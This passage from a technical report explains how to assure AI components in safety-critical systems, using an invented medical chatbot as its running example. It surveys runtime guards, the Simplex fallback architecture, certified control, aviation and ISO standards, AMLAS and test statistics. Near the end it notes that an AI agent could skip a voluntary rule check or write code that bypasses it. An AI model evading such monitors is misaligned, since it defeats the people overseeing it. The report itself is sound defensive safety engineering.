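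Practitioners nevertheless recommend separation. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed eighteen senior practitioners in March and April 2026. A telecoms architect argued that one AI should not produce both the code and its guardrails, for the same reason that developers should not be the only people to test their own work: "Otherwise you test what you implemented and not what you should." A practitioner in educational technology described using one language model to check another's output. Bosch and colleagues also found that containing AI this way is expensive because it requires duplicate models, separate data and more complicated infrastructure.

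The interviews are evidence of what experienced people believe, and the sample was not meant to be representative. They did not measure how many errors a second model catches, and many of the examples concern writing software rather than guarding a live system. Two language models trained on much the same text could also make the same errors. The chatbot's operator should therefore test the classifier on messages the language model handles badly, rather than assume that developing them separately has made their errors different.

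Architecture 6 combines the different perception systems into one local model. Combining them can introduce new errors, as the Uber crash showed. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer a method that uses the local model to predict what the sensors should report next, and then corrects the model when the prediction is wrong. If a vehicle that the car has been following disappears from view, the large prediction error triggers a slower, more deliberate process that looks for an explanation, such as a white truck hidden against white clouds. That process adds the suspected truck to the model, and the car can change lanes as a precaution. Bloomfield and Rushby give the resulting model only "weak" assurance, which they associate with failure rates of around one in a thousand, compared with one in a billion for "strong" assurance.

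Weak assurance is much more useful when the system also has a backup, as in Architecture 7, because the combined picture then has to support only the claim that the backup will rarely need to act. For example, the main system might classify an object on the road as a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it. If the backup were the only protection, it would detect an obstruction at the last moment and brake hard. A safety system with a more cautious picture could change lanes earlier.

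Architecture 8 replaces the single backup with several, each designed for a narrow set of conditions that Bloomfield and Rushby call a "micro-ODD", after the operational design domain. In heavy traffic, the car might use forward radar and emergency braking. On a motorway, it might use longer-range cameras with conventional image processing, and respond by slowing down. Each backup could then be less crude, but the system also needs an assured detector to choose between them. Bloomfield and Rushby think the detector's task is simple enough that it might not need AI, but the design is a proposal and they report no working example.

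### The Simplex architecture

A guard also needs a safe action to fall back on, and it has to act while that action can still work. The Simplex architecture, which dates from 1994, is a method for doing this. Engineers first used it to try out new controllers on dangerous equipment. It has three parts:

- The *advanced controller* performs well but carries no guarantee of safety. It can be a neural network.
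- The *trusted fallback* is a simpler controller that engineers can analyse, even if it only brings the system to a halt.
- The *switching logic* monitors the system and determines which controller is in charge.

Engineers first work out the states from which the fallback can always recover. The advanced controller operates the system while it stays within that region. When the system reaches the edge, the switching logic hands control to the fallback and returns it to the advanced controller only once the system is well inside the region again. In a related arrangement on the Boeing 777, a secondary controller based on the control laws of the older 747 keeps the aircraft within the earlier design's limits.

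Nesti, Salamini and colleagues built two such systems, described in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (2026). In both, software called a hypervisor divided one computer chip into two isolated parts. The neural network ran in the part the team treated as untrustworthy. The switching logic and the fallback ran in the other part, which also controlled the motors, so the network could not move anything directly.

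Their first system was a Furuta pendulum, a rod that swings freely at the end of a motor-driven horizontal arm. The controller has to keep the rod balanced upright. Four numbers describe its state **x**, namely the angles of the arm and the rod and the speed at which each is changing. The switching logic combines them into an instability index,

**x**<sup>T</sup>*P***x**,

where *P* is a table of sixteen numbers that the team calculated from the behaviour of the fallback. The index is 0 at perfect balance. All states with an index below 1 form an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere in four dimensions, which Nesti and colleagues fitted inside the region from which the fallback can recover. The fallback takes over when the index reaches 1 and hands back control when it drops below 0.1. Without that gap, the two controllers could swap places rapidly and make the pendulum unstable.

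When an experimenter gave the pendulum a strong push, the network drove it towards instability. The switching logic handed control to the fallback, which restored the balance, and the network then resumed control. The slowest recorded round trip between the trusted part and the network took 3.98 milliseconds of the 4-millisecond control cycle. The switching logic also checked that the network's latest command was fresh, so a late command could trigger the fallback.

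The guarantee is weaker than the formula suggests. A bad command could move the pendulum from inside the ellipsoid to an unrecoverable state in a single step, so the switching logic should check the predicted next state instead of the current one. The team omitted this check because of limits on time and computing power, and reported that the problem never arose in its experiments. It tested the ellipsoid by sampling points on the boundary while varying the simulated pendulum's parameters by 5%. It found no state that the index wrongly treated as recoverable, but acknowledged that sampling cannot give an absolute guarantee.

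The other system was a small rover that had to drive along a corridor about 20 metres long with two turns. Its switching logic used distances from lidar and ignored the camera. As the rover approached a wall or obstacle, the fallback limited its speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and finally stopped it until a human operator allowed it to continue. The rover stopped safely when the team sent it towards a wall at close to its top speed of 3 metres per second. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of it, the system triggered a stop within the lidar's 100-millisecond cycle. The team also simulated an attack that doubled the speeds the network could request. The rover weaved along the corridor and the fallback limited its speed several times, but the rover reached the end without an emergency stop.

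These demonstrations did not measure a failure rate, and three of the researchers declared equity or stocks in the company that makes the hypervisor. The rover also shows how a guard can depend on the component it checks. Because the corridor was only about two metres wide, the team made the safety zones at the sides small to avoid needless stops. The team justified this partly on the grounds that the network could not normally request more than 1 metre per second. The simulated attack removed that limit. The rover still got through, but a safety argument for the side zones could not have relied on a limit inside the untrusted part.

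Both systems could measure the danger directly, as an angle or a distance. The chatbot's language model resembles the advanced controller, and its fixed emergency message is a good trusted fallback. But the chatbot cannot measure danger directly, so its switching logic has to use the learned classifier to recognise an emergency.

### Making the AI show its evidence

One response to this problem was to have the AI find the evidence that an action is safe, and have a simple program only check that evidence. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) developed this idea for self-driving cars. It argues that Simplex adds a second controller but still relies on the software that interprets raw sensor data. Giving the monitor its own simple perception would not solve this, because a monitor needs three conflicting properties. It should be *verifiable* (small enough to prove correct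 or test exhaustively), *tolerant* (intervening only when necessary) and *sensitive* (preventing accidents across a wide range of ordinary conditions). In snow, for example, lidar reflects off the flakes. A simple monitor that reacts to every close reflection will brake for snow, and one that ignores scattered reflections may miss a motorcycle. Software that can reliably tell snow from a motorcycle is likely to be too complicated to verify.

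In certified control, the main controller does the complicated filtering and then sends the monitor a *certificate*. This contains the proposed action and a selection of sensor readings, which the sensor has digitally signed so that the controller cannot forge them. For driving straight ahead, the monitor made three checks on the lidar points:

- Every point is at least the car's stopping distance away.
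- The points extend across the whole width and height of the lane ahead.
- No gap between neighbouring points is larger than a set limit.

A laser pulse that comes back from beyond the stopping distance must have had a clear path to that point. If enough such pulses cover the lane, no obstacle that is both wider and taller than the gaps can be within the stopping distance. The controller can leave out reflections from snowflakes, but if it leaves out too many points, the gaps become too large and the monitor rejects the certificate.

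Jackson and colleagues tested this on a one-tenth-scale car, with confetti as snow. The monitor accepted certificates that the road was clear despite the confetti. When the team made the controller wrongly filter out plastic cables, which stood in for fallen branches, the monitor rejected the certificate. The monitor had 32 lines of code and the controller had 2,162, all but 98 of them from two software libraries. The team proved by hand that the monitor's code was correct and used an automated solver to check the geometric argument for up to 100 points.

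The certificate could not distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size, and it could miss a tall, thin pole. It also took the lane's position as given. The team designed separate certificates for lane-finding but had not verified the code that checked them. A bug that prevented the controller from producing a valid certificate would halt the car even on an empty road, which is a serious drawback wherever stopping is dangerous.

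The chatbot can use the same idea for medication questions. The language model would have to name the approved leaflet it is quoting, and a short program would check that the passage matches the leaflet word for word. This would prevent an invented dose but not the mistake with the heart pills, because the passage about caffeine is a genuine quotation. A clear path for a laser beam is physical evidence that the road is empty, whereas a chatbot has no comparable evidence that a user is not in danger.

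### What the standards cover

Aviation has a published standard for this kind of architecture, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021). It describes run-time assurance as an alternative to "design-time assurance", in which engineers show in advance that each component contributes to safe operation. The standard covers aircraft functions that are too complex to assure in advance or were not developed to traditional aerospace standards. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the 2017 edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior*, which applied to unmanned aircraft and which ASTM now lists as historical. The current title refers to aircraft systems in general. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who include engineers from Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration, explain the reasons for the revision.

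Guidance for other industries is less settled. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (January 2024), distinguishes between AI inside a safety function, a conventional safety function that protects people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. The chatbot's guard falls into the first category because its rules act on the classifier's output. Its developers therefore have to justify the classifier, even though the readable rules make the guard look like a conventional safety function.

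The planned successor to the 2024 report is ISO/IEC TS 22440, which has the same title, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, but several parts. Part 1 will set requirements, including some for architectures. Work on it began in February 2025, according to its entry at DIN, the German standards body (*Artificial intelligence*). Part 3 will give example applications, and the comment period on its committee draft closed on April 11, 2026. Until the final text appears, a team can use the 2024 report as guidance but cannot claim to comply with the new requirements.

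### Controls beyond the guard

A guard is only one way to reduce a risk. In its December 2024 white paper, the University of York asked whether "guardrails" was too simple an idea, and how safety engineering could help people develop more specific controls for AI. Workplace safety uses a hierarchy of five kinds of control, ranked from most to least preferred.

| Kind of control | In a workshop | For the chatbot |
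|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Stop using a toxic solvent | Do not answer medication questions |
| Substitution | Use a less toxic solvent | Replace free text with approved passages |
| Engineering controls | Install an extractor fan | Put the classifier and the rules between the language model and the user |
| Administrative controls | Limit the time each worker spends near the solvent | Have a pharmacist review a sample of conversations every day |
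| Personal protective equipment | Give workers masks | Keep the emergency number on the screen for the user to call |

The ranking favours controls that do not depend on people behaving correctly, but it is less reliable when a control contains machine learning. The guard is in the middle of the table, but it fails whenever the classifier puts an emergency in the wrong class. The emergency number is at the bottom because the user has to notice it and act, yet it stays on the screen whatever the classifier does. Elimination may lead people who cannot ask the chatbot about their medicines to ask a less careful one. The operator should therefore compare the controls by what they depend on, as well as by their place in the hierarchy.

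For the invented chatbot, a reasonable design keeps the classifier separate from the rules, shows the emergency number above every reply, and checks each leaflet passage against the approved text. Only the display of the number can be assured without trusting the AI, and that guarantees very little. If the classifier missed the overdose in the heart-pills message, the user would still receive the caffeine leaflet, with the emergency number above it.

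## Certifying the hazard classifier

The invented chatbot responds correctly to the user who took too many heart pills only if its classifier recognises the emergency. Certifying the classifier means convincing independent reviewers that it rarely misses an emergency. No single profession can check the whole claim, which might be that, for adults writing in English, the classifier puts at most 1% of emergency messages in a less restrictive class.

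| Reviewer | What they can judge | What the team must show them |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Whether the labels are right and the examples resemble real patients | The labelling instructions, every labeller's answers and the full text of every miss |
| Statistician | Whether the test supports the stated miss rate | How the team drew the sample, how many emergencies it contained and whether anyone had used it before |
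| Machine-learning engineer | Whether the training was sound and kept separate from the test | The data sets, the training records and the versions the team rejected |
| Safety engineer | Whether the stated miss rate is low enough for the chatbot | The hazard analysis behind the requirement |

The NHS document *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*, last edited in February 2023, lists ways health professionals can help: describing the clinical setting, helping to write the safety requirements, checking the data and judging the integrated system. The list omits testing the model itself, although manufacturers may depart from the list. The chatbot's clinicians should take part in this testing too, because a statistician who counts three misses cannot tell whether they were mild allergic reactions or overdoses.

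### The AMLAS method

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the University of York's method for building this kind of case. The method has six stages that run alongside development, and the team can return to an earlier stage if it finds a problem in a later one. At the end of each stage, the team fills in a standard argument pattern with its own evidence. The completed patterns form the safety case for the learned component. For the chatbot, this safety case is the classifier's component subcase.

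The *scoping* stage starts from the hazards of the whole system. The chatbot's safety engineer writes a requirement that mentions no technology: the classifier shall recognise messages from people who need emergency care within the hour. Other protections, such as the emergency number above every reply, can make this requirement less demanding. But users learn to ignore the number, so the team should claim little risk reduction from it. AMLAS takes the system's requirements as given, so someone has to show separately that they are right.

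*Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2023) illustrates how a claim about a component differs from a claim about the whole system. In its example, a neural network uses a wing-mounted camera to estimate how far a taxiing unmanned aircraft is from the runway's centreline. Staying on the runway is a safety property of the aircraft, and it also depends on the steering. The corresponding claim for the network is about the size of its measurement errors. Similarly, the chatbot's classifier needs a claim about the hazards it misses.

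In the *requirements* stage, the team turns the scoping requirement into quantities it can measure. In one of Hawkins and colleagues' examples, a car must identify pedestrians at a crossing from 50 metres away. For the neural network, this becomes a rule that the box it draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that would fit. The requirements must cover both performance and robustness, which means working well on inputs that differ somewhat from the training examples. The chatbot's list might be:

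- The classifier misses at most 1% of emergencies.
- It falsely restricts at most 2% of other messages.
- Its scores near the threshold are accurate to within a stated margin.
- Typing errors, slang or a second question in the same message raise the miss rate by no more than a stated amount.

The evidence from this stage is the list and a record of the clinicians' review of whether a classifier that met every item would be good enough.

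The *data* stage produces a written specification for the data, a log of how the team collected and labelled it, and the results of checks against the specification. Hawkins and colleagues ask whether data is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. In one of their examples, 93.6% of the training data for a DeepMind model that detects acute kidney failure came from men. A chatbot trained mostly on messages from young adults could have a similar gap. On accuracy, they cite a study of retinal images in which the error rate of an unchanged model fell by 30% when three specialists settled disputed labels by adjudication instead of majority vote.

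The team divides its data into three sets. Developers train the model on the first and use the second for their own tests. They never see the third, the verification data, because they could otherwise fix the model's errors on those examples without fixing the wider weakness behind them.

Hawkins and colleagues want the people who collect verification data to look for realistic ways to break the model. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but it makes the failure rate on that data a poor estimate of the failure rate in service. The chatbot's team therefore needs two hidden test sets, one made of difficult messages and one drawn at random from real use. The miss rate in the claim should come from the random set.

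In *model learning*, the developers keep a development log of why they chose this type of model and these settings, and of their own test results. In *verification*, people who did not build the model test it against every requirement. The more critical the model, the more independent these testers should be, and they may need to come from another organisation. They have to show in their log that the developers had no access to the hidden data.

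Verifiers can also prove some properties of a network mathematically, but these are seldom the properties users care about. Hawkins and colleagues point out that a proof about one image, covering changes of less than 0.06 in its pixel values, is little evidence of how the network performs in rain. Similarly, a proof that the classifier tolerates one changed letter would be little evidence of how it performs on messages from frightened people.

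During *deployment*, the team connects the classifier to the rest of the chatbot and tests them together on realistic scenarios. It can also run the classifier on live messages while an existing service answers the users. The team keeps a log of expected errors and how the system should respond to each, and arranges to monitor its assumptions after release.

Hawkins and colleagues published this first version before trying it on a planned set of case studies. *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025) reports that teams have since applied AMLAS in healthcare, the car industry and aerospace. The method specifies which claims need evidence, but not the acceptable miss rate or the size of the test.

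### Why overall accuracy is the wrong measure

Suppose the chatbot receives 100,000 messages, of which 200 (0.2%) are emergencies. A program that never reports an emergency is right 99.8% of the time.

Accuracy can also rank two working classifiers in the wrong order. If classifier A misses 100 of the 200 emergencies and makes no other mistakes, its accuracy is 99.9%. If classifier B misses two emergencies and sends the emergency message to 998 people who don't need it, its accuracy is 99.0%. With a miss counted as 99 false restrictions, as before, A's mistakes are equivalent to 9,900 false restrictions and B's to 1,196, about an eighth as many.

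The miss rate alone isn't enough either, because a classifier that labels every case an emergency has a miss rate of zero. Reviewers need a table that shows how many cases of each true class were assigned to each reported class. Hawkins and colleagues reproduce such tables for a system that refers patients with eye disease. The system classified urgent cases as routine 13 times, and one of the human specialists made the same mistake 20 times on the same test. Even these counts give equal weight to all mistakes of one kind. *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* warns that a high score can come mainly from typical cases of a disease and reveal little about performance on its rare variants.

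### How many emergencies the test needs

Let *m* be the true miss rate. If emergencies are independent of one another, the probability that a classifier gets through *n* of them without a miss is (1 − *m*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To support a miss rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence, the test must be long enough that a classifier with a miss rate of exactly 1% would have at most a 5% chance of a perfect result:

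0.99<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

The test therefore needs 299 emergencies. For a miss rate of 0.1%, the same calculation gives 2,995. Dividing 3 by the miss rate gives approximately the same numbers. The 95% means that a classifier that falls short of the target has at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It does not mean that this classifier has a 95% chance of meeting the target.

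A team that wants to allow for a few misses needs a longer test.

| Misses allowed | Emergencies needed to support 1% | Emergencies needed to support 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 628 | 6,294 |

The team must choose a row before the test begins. If it plans for no misses, finds one, and then extends the test to 473, it gives a weak classifier a second chance to pass.

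Finding the emergencies takes the most work. If 0.2% of messages are emergencies, the team can expect to find 299 of them in about 150,000 random messages. A clinician who spent 30 seconds on each message would need about 1,250 hours. Supporting a miss rate of 0.1% would take roughly 1.5 million messages.

Reading only the messages that the classifier flags would save time but leave out every emergency it missed. The team could instead use a separate screening tool to sort messages into likely and unlikely emergencies, then label all the likely ones and a random 1% of the rest. This takes much less reading, but each emergency found in the 1% sample stands for about 100 in the full set. One or two of them could change the estimated miss rate considerably, so the simple table no longer applies.

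### What can go wrong with the calculation

The test cases must be independent. If the 299 emergencies came from only 50 users, and the classifier caught either all of a user's emergencies or none of them, the test would really contain 50 cases. A perfect result would then show only that the miss rate is below about 5.8%. Paraphrasing also leaves fewer independent cases, as with ChatGPT Health's 64 emergency responses, which came from only two scenarios.

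The messages in the test must also resemble those the chatbot will receive. A team with too few real emergency messages might ask clinicians to write some, but clinicians tend to describe symptoms more clearly than the people who have them. A random sample of last year's messages avoids this problem, though it will not include this year's slang, mentions of a newly approved drug, or messages from new users when the chatbot launches in another country.

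Wrong labels can hide misses. If 2% of real emergencies look so ordinary that both the clinicians and the classifier take them for general questions, the test will not count them as emergencies, and the classifier can score perfectly with a true miss rate of about 2%. Testing on more messages labelled the same way would not reveal the problem. To look for these misses, the team could follow up a sample of users to learn what happened to them, where consent and privacy law allow it, or have new clinicians relabel some of the messages marked harmless.

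The calculation also assumes that the team runs the test once. Suppose it tests ten versions, each with a true miss rate of 1% and each on a fresh set of 299 emergencies, and releases any that passes. The chance that at least one passes by luck is about 40%. Reviewers should therefore ask to see the failed tests as well as the successful one.

### Calibration and robustness

The rule owners' threshold of 0.01 works as intended only if the scores near it are accurate. To check this, the team can have clinicians label 1,000 random messages with scores close to 0.008. If the scores are accurate, about eight of the messages should be emergencies. If the clinicians find eight, the team can say with 95% confidence that the true proportion is below about 1.4%. If they find 30, the scores in that range are much too low. Here the team may use the classifier to select the messages, because the claim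 is only about messages with those scores.

A threshold of 0.01 does not produce a miss rate of 1%, even if the scores are perfectly calibrated. Suppose that 90,000 of the 100,000 messages score below the threshold, with an average score of 0.0002. About 18 of them will be emergencies, so the classifier will miss about 9% of the 200 emergencies. The threshold may be right for the operator's costs even though the classifier misses too many emergencies to meet its requirement. The team would then have to improve the classifier or accept more false restrictions.

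To test robustness, the team can rewrite known emergencies with spelling mistakes, slang or an unrelated question at the end, and count how often the class changes. These rewritten messages don't count as additional independent emergencies. The number of variations grows quickly. Hawkins and colleagues consider a system that reads 43 types of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight degrees of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. Few teams can test every combination, so Hawkins and colleagues expect a list of the gaps and a reason why each is acceptable.

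### A proposed certificate for emergency braking

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a statistical certificate for robustness. A public authority sets an acceptable probability of failure, *δ*, and the range, *ε*, of disturbances such as glare or sensor noise that the system must withstand. The developer then measures whether the system meets that standard. The chatbot's rule owners and classifier team divide their work in a similar way.

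The measurement uses a method called RoMA, which needs no access to the inside of the network. It works as follows:

1. Take an image that the network classifies correctly and make many randomly disturbed copies, all within *ε*.
2. For each copy, record the confidence that the network gives to its most favoured wrong answer.
3. Check whether these confidences follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and rescale them if they do not.
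4. Use the curve to calculate how likely a disturbance is to push a wrong answer above a chosen level of confidence.

An extension called gRoMA repeats this for a random sample of images in one category, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error. In an earlier comparison on networks of about 300 neurons, RoMA's estimates were within 1% of the exact values and took less than 16 minutes to compute, while the exact calculation took hours.

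Levy and Perl illustrate the certificate with an automatic emergency braking system that has to detect pedestrians. They take aviation's limit of 10<sup>−9</sup> failures per operating hour and divide it among glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise according to how often each occurs. They describe the procedure but do not report how many images they tested or what failure rate they found, and they leave a full trial on a real system to future work.

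The arithmetic suggests that none could earn this one soon. The sampling margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. For a margin *t* and a permitted error probability *α*, the number of images must satisfy

*n* ≥ ln(1/*α*) / (2*t*<sup>2</sup>).

Levy and Perl note that developers can calculate *n* in advance for a limit of 10<sup>−9</sup> and 99% confidence, but they do not give its value. Since the margin cannot exceed the limit, *n* is at least 2.3 × 10<sup>18</sup>. A developer who tested a million images a second would need about 73,000 years. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is conservative. For a 1% limit at 95% confidence, it requires almost 15,000 cases even when the estimated failure rate is zero, compared with the 299 calculated above.

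The result would also cover less than a braking system needs. RoMA begins with images that the network classifies correctly, so it leaves out pedestrians whom the network misses under ordinary conditions. It measures failures per image, but the limit is a rate per hour. Estimating a probability of one in a billion from a bell curve also requires the curve to be accurate about six standard deviations from its centre, where a practical sample will contain no data.

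For text, RoMA's formal guarantee also may not hold, because it requires the confidences to be normally distributed. When researchers added random typing errors to the inputs of language models, the confidences often failed the normality test, even after rescaling, although two estimates were still within 0.2 percentage points of the exact values. The chatbot's team could use RoMA to look for fragile messages, but should keep basing its claim on the simple count of misses.

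### Estimates for each situation

A single miss rate can hide a group of people whom the classifier almost always misses. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) address this by dividing the operational design domain into situations, such as rain at night, and making a separate estimate for each. They tested the method on the YOLOv12 object detector, using the 10,000 validation images from a collection of American driving scenes, and recorded whether the detector found each person in the images.

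If the detector finds *r* people in a situation and misses *s*, its estimated detection rate is (*r* + 1)/(*r* + *s* + 2), with an uncertainty score of 2/(*r* + *s* + 2). The added numbers represent an initial assumption that the detector is as likely to find a person as to miss one. This assumption matters less as evidence accumulates.

| Situation | People in the images | People detected | Estimated detection rate | Uncertainty |
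|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations together | 24,650 | 16,101 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The detector missed 17 of 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk, despite the apparent precision of the overall figure. If the 22 cases were independent, the true detection rate in these conditions would almost certainly be below 50%. But they may not be independent, since several people can appear in the same image, and this makes the estimate less certain than the calculation implies. Herd and colleagues recommend restricting use in these conditions or collecting more data. Restriction seems the better choice until the data arrives.

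The method also helps engineers avoid drawing strong conclusions from very little evidence. The images contained only one truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it. A simple percentage would give a detection rate of zero. CUBICS gives 0.33 with an uncertainty of 0.67, which indicates that the detector's performance on trucks in those conditions is still unknown.

When it is unclear which situation applies, CUBICS divides each result among the possible situations according to their probability. A miss that had an 80% chance of occurring in rain counts as 0.8 of a miss in rain and 0.2 of a miss in dry weather. Confident mistakes about the situation distort the estimates more. Herd and colleagues deliberately assigned some clear-day results to the foggy category, and even a small number made the detector appear noticeably better in fog. Their formula also gives the same weight to missing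 a distant pedestrian as to missing one directly in front of the car, and it keeps old results at full weight even if the detector's performance has changed.

For the chatbot, the situations might be combinations of language, age group and type of emergency. If 1% of emergency messages are in Welsh, the classifier could miss every one of them and still have an overall miss rate of 1%. Making a separate claim for each group takes much more data, though. Four languages and six types of emergency make 24 groups, and supporting a 1% miss rate in each would take at least 7,176 emergencies. If emergencies make up 0.2% of messages, the team would have to read about 3.6 million messages to find that many, or more if some groups are rare. A realistic team would choose a few groups where misses are most likely or most harmful, test those separately and list the others as untested.

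### Standards in late 2026

Carmakers have been able to work from ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, since ISO issued it in December 2024. It is a publicly available specification, which needs less consensus than a full international standard.

Aviation's rules for AI are still unfinished. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published a concept paper with guidance on "learning assurance", which means showing that a model's training was sound. The guidance covers only AI that assists people or works in a team with them. EASA's first proposal for regulation covers the same two kinds of AI, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. The proposal provides a general framework for supervised and unsupervised machine learning, and EASA planned a second proposal in 2026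 to adapt the framework to particular areas of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency was still moving towards those domain-specific requirements.

SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, are jointly developing the detailed engineering standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. The committee began work in 2019. According to SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the US Federal Aviation Administration, an SAE ballot on the draft drew about 1,800 comments and the committee hoped to publish in June 2026. That date has passed, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists ED-324 as a draft with a target publication date of December 31, 2026.

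The first edition will cover only models that learn from labelled examples before release and do not change afterwards. It goes no higher than development assurance level C, on a scale from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for those with no effect on safety. A learned component whose failure could bring down an aircraft would need a different route to approval. The committee left out information security and human factors, and plans to cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, in the next edition.

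None of these documents applies to a medical chatbot, but the chatbot's team could borrow a definition from the aviation draft. SAE International & EUROCAE define a "machine learning constituent" as one or more models and the data processing needed to run them, assured as a single unit. If the chatbot corrects spelling or translates a message before the classifier processes it, those steps belong inside the unit, and the hidden tests should start from the message as the user typed it.

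## Writing and certifying the rules on permitted outputs

The classifier outputs a score for each hazard class and, for messages unlike its training data, an "unknown" signal. The rules use these outputs to determine what the chatbot may send. Certifying the rules involves checking that they are the right rules and that the software applies them correctly.

### The chatbot's rule table

The rules begin by converting the scores into a single class, using the rule owners' thresholds:

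1. If the emergency score is above 0.01, the class is "emergency or self-harm".
2. Otherwise, if the "unknown" signal is on, the class is "unknown".
3. Otherwise, if the medication score is above 0.1, the class is "medication question".
4. Otherwise, the class is "general question".

The message about the heart pills has an emergency score of 0.08, so it stops at the first line. The rules then look up the class and the context in a table of permitted outputs.

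| Hazard class | Adult, no human has joined | Minor, no human has joined | A human has joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency or self-harm | Emergency message, transfer to a human | Emergency message, transfer to a human | Emergency message |
| Unknown | Emergency message, transfer to a human | Emergency message, transfer to a human | Emergency message |
| Medication question | Emergency message, transfer, referral to a pharmacist, leaflet passages | Emergency message, transfer, referral to a pharmacist | Emergency message |
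| General question | Emergency message, transfer, referral, leaflet passages, free text with no diagnosis or dose | Emergency message, transfer, referral, free text with no diagnosis or dose | Emergency message |

The leaflets give adult doses, so the rules withhold them from minors. The last column applies to both adults and minors, so twelve cells cover all sixteen combinations.

The rules need duties as well as permissions, because a chatbot that never replied would break none of the permissions. In the top two rows, the chatbot must send the emergency message and, if no human has joined, start a transfer. In the other rows, it must send at least one permitted output unless a human has joined.

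### Properties to check

| Property | Example of a fault | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Every input has an answer | No rule covers a user whose age is blank | Try every combination |
| No two rules conflict | One rule sends leaflets to minors and another forbids it | Try every combination, or use an automated solver for a large rule set |
| "Unknown" leads to the most restrictive safe response | A message in an unsupported language receives free text | Compare the rows, and ask clinicians whether the response is safe |
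| A more severe class never permits more | The medication row permits an output that the general row forbids | Compare the rows |
| No output can bypass the rules | A "try again" button sends the language model's draft straight to the user | Inspect or formally verify every route to the user |

The sixteen combinations cover only cases where every input is present and valid. But each of the two scores can be above its threshold, not above it, or invalid. The "unknown" signal, the user's age group and the record of whether a human has joined can each have one of two values or be blank. There are therefore 3<sup>5</sup>, or 243, combinations, and a program can try them all instantly.

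Trying them all would reveal a serious fault in the numbered list. When a calculation fails, many programming languages return a special value called "not a number", and any test of whether this value is above or below another gives "no". If the classifier returned it for both scores, neither would count as above its threshold, and the message would be classed as a general question, the least restrictive class. Reversing the tests fixes this. A message then counts as a general question only when both scores are confirmed to be at or below their thresholds, and invalid scores lead to "unknown".

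Blank entries need similar care, because the response to uncertainty has to be safe as well as restrictive. A blank age should count as "minor", since the minors' column never permits more than the adults' column. But a blank in the record of whether a human has joined should count as "no", even though the last column permits the least. Otherwise the chatbot might leave a user waiting for a human who hasn't joined.

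The team checks that each row contains every output in the row above it, so that a more severe class never permits an output that a less severe class forbids. The simpler table given at the start for this chatbot fails this check because it permits the emergency message only in an emergency. With the new table, classifying a message too severely can never permit an output that its true class forbids.

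A table that permitted only the emergency message and a transfer in every cell would pass all these checks but be useless. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024) defines a check for this problem. A rule set is overly restrictive for a purpose if it permits no behaviour that would achieve that purpose. The team could list purposes such as "an adult who asks about ibuprofen can receive the leaflet" and test the table against each one.

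The table cannot show whether outputs can bypass it, since that depends on the surrounding software. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, distinguish voluntary compliance, in which an AI agent calls the rule-checking software itself and could skip the call, from enforced compliance, in which no action can happen without the check. To enforce compliance in the chatbot, the operator could give only the guard the credentials to send messages. Enforcement is harder when an AI can write and run its own code, because the code may bypass the check in a way the designers did not foresee. Kaptein and colleagues leave this problem open.

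The guard can also crash. Kaptein and colleagues argue that actions should then stop by default wherever regulation requires guarantees. A chatbot that stopped completely would leave someone in danger without help, so the emergency number must stay on the screen even when the guard has crashed.

### Inconsistent rules in the 1980s

*An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* (Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, 1982) described a program for finding gaps and conflicts in the rules of ONCOCIN, an expert system that advised Stanford physicians on cancer treatment. The program grouped the rules that set the same parameter, listed every combination of their conditions, and looked for combinations covered by no rule or by more than one.

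In a worked example, seven rules set the dose of one chemotherapy drug based on whether the patient's blood counts were high enough for a full dose, whether this was the first treatment cycle, and whether it was the first cycle after significant radiation. Two of the eight combinations of these conditions had no rule, both for patients whose blood counts called for a lower dose. In another combination, two rules gave different doses because only one reduced the dose for low blood counts. The program also found two duplicate rules, which could conflict if someone changed only one of them.

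Suwa and colleagues warned that even hundreds of test runs can rarely guarantee that such a rule base is free of errors. They traced some errors to misunderstandings that arose when a medical expert who did not understand computers explained the rules to an engineer who did not understand medicine. Often neither noticed the misunderstanding until the system gave a wrong answer.

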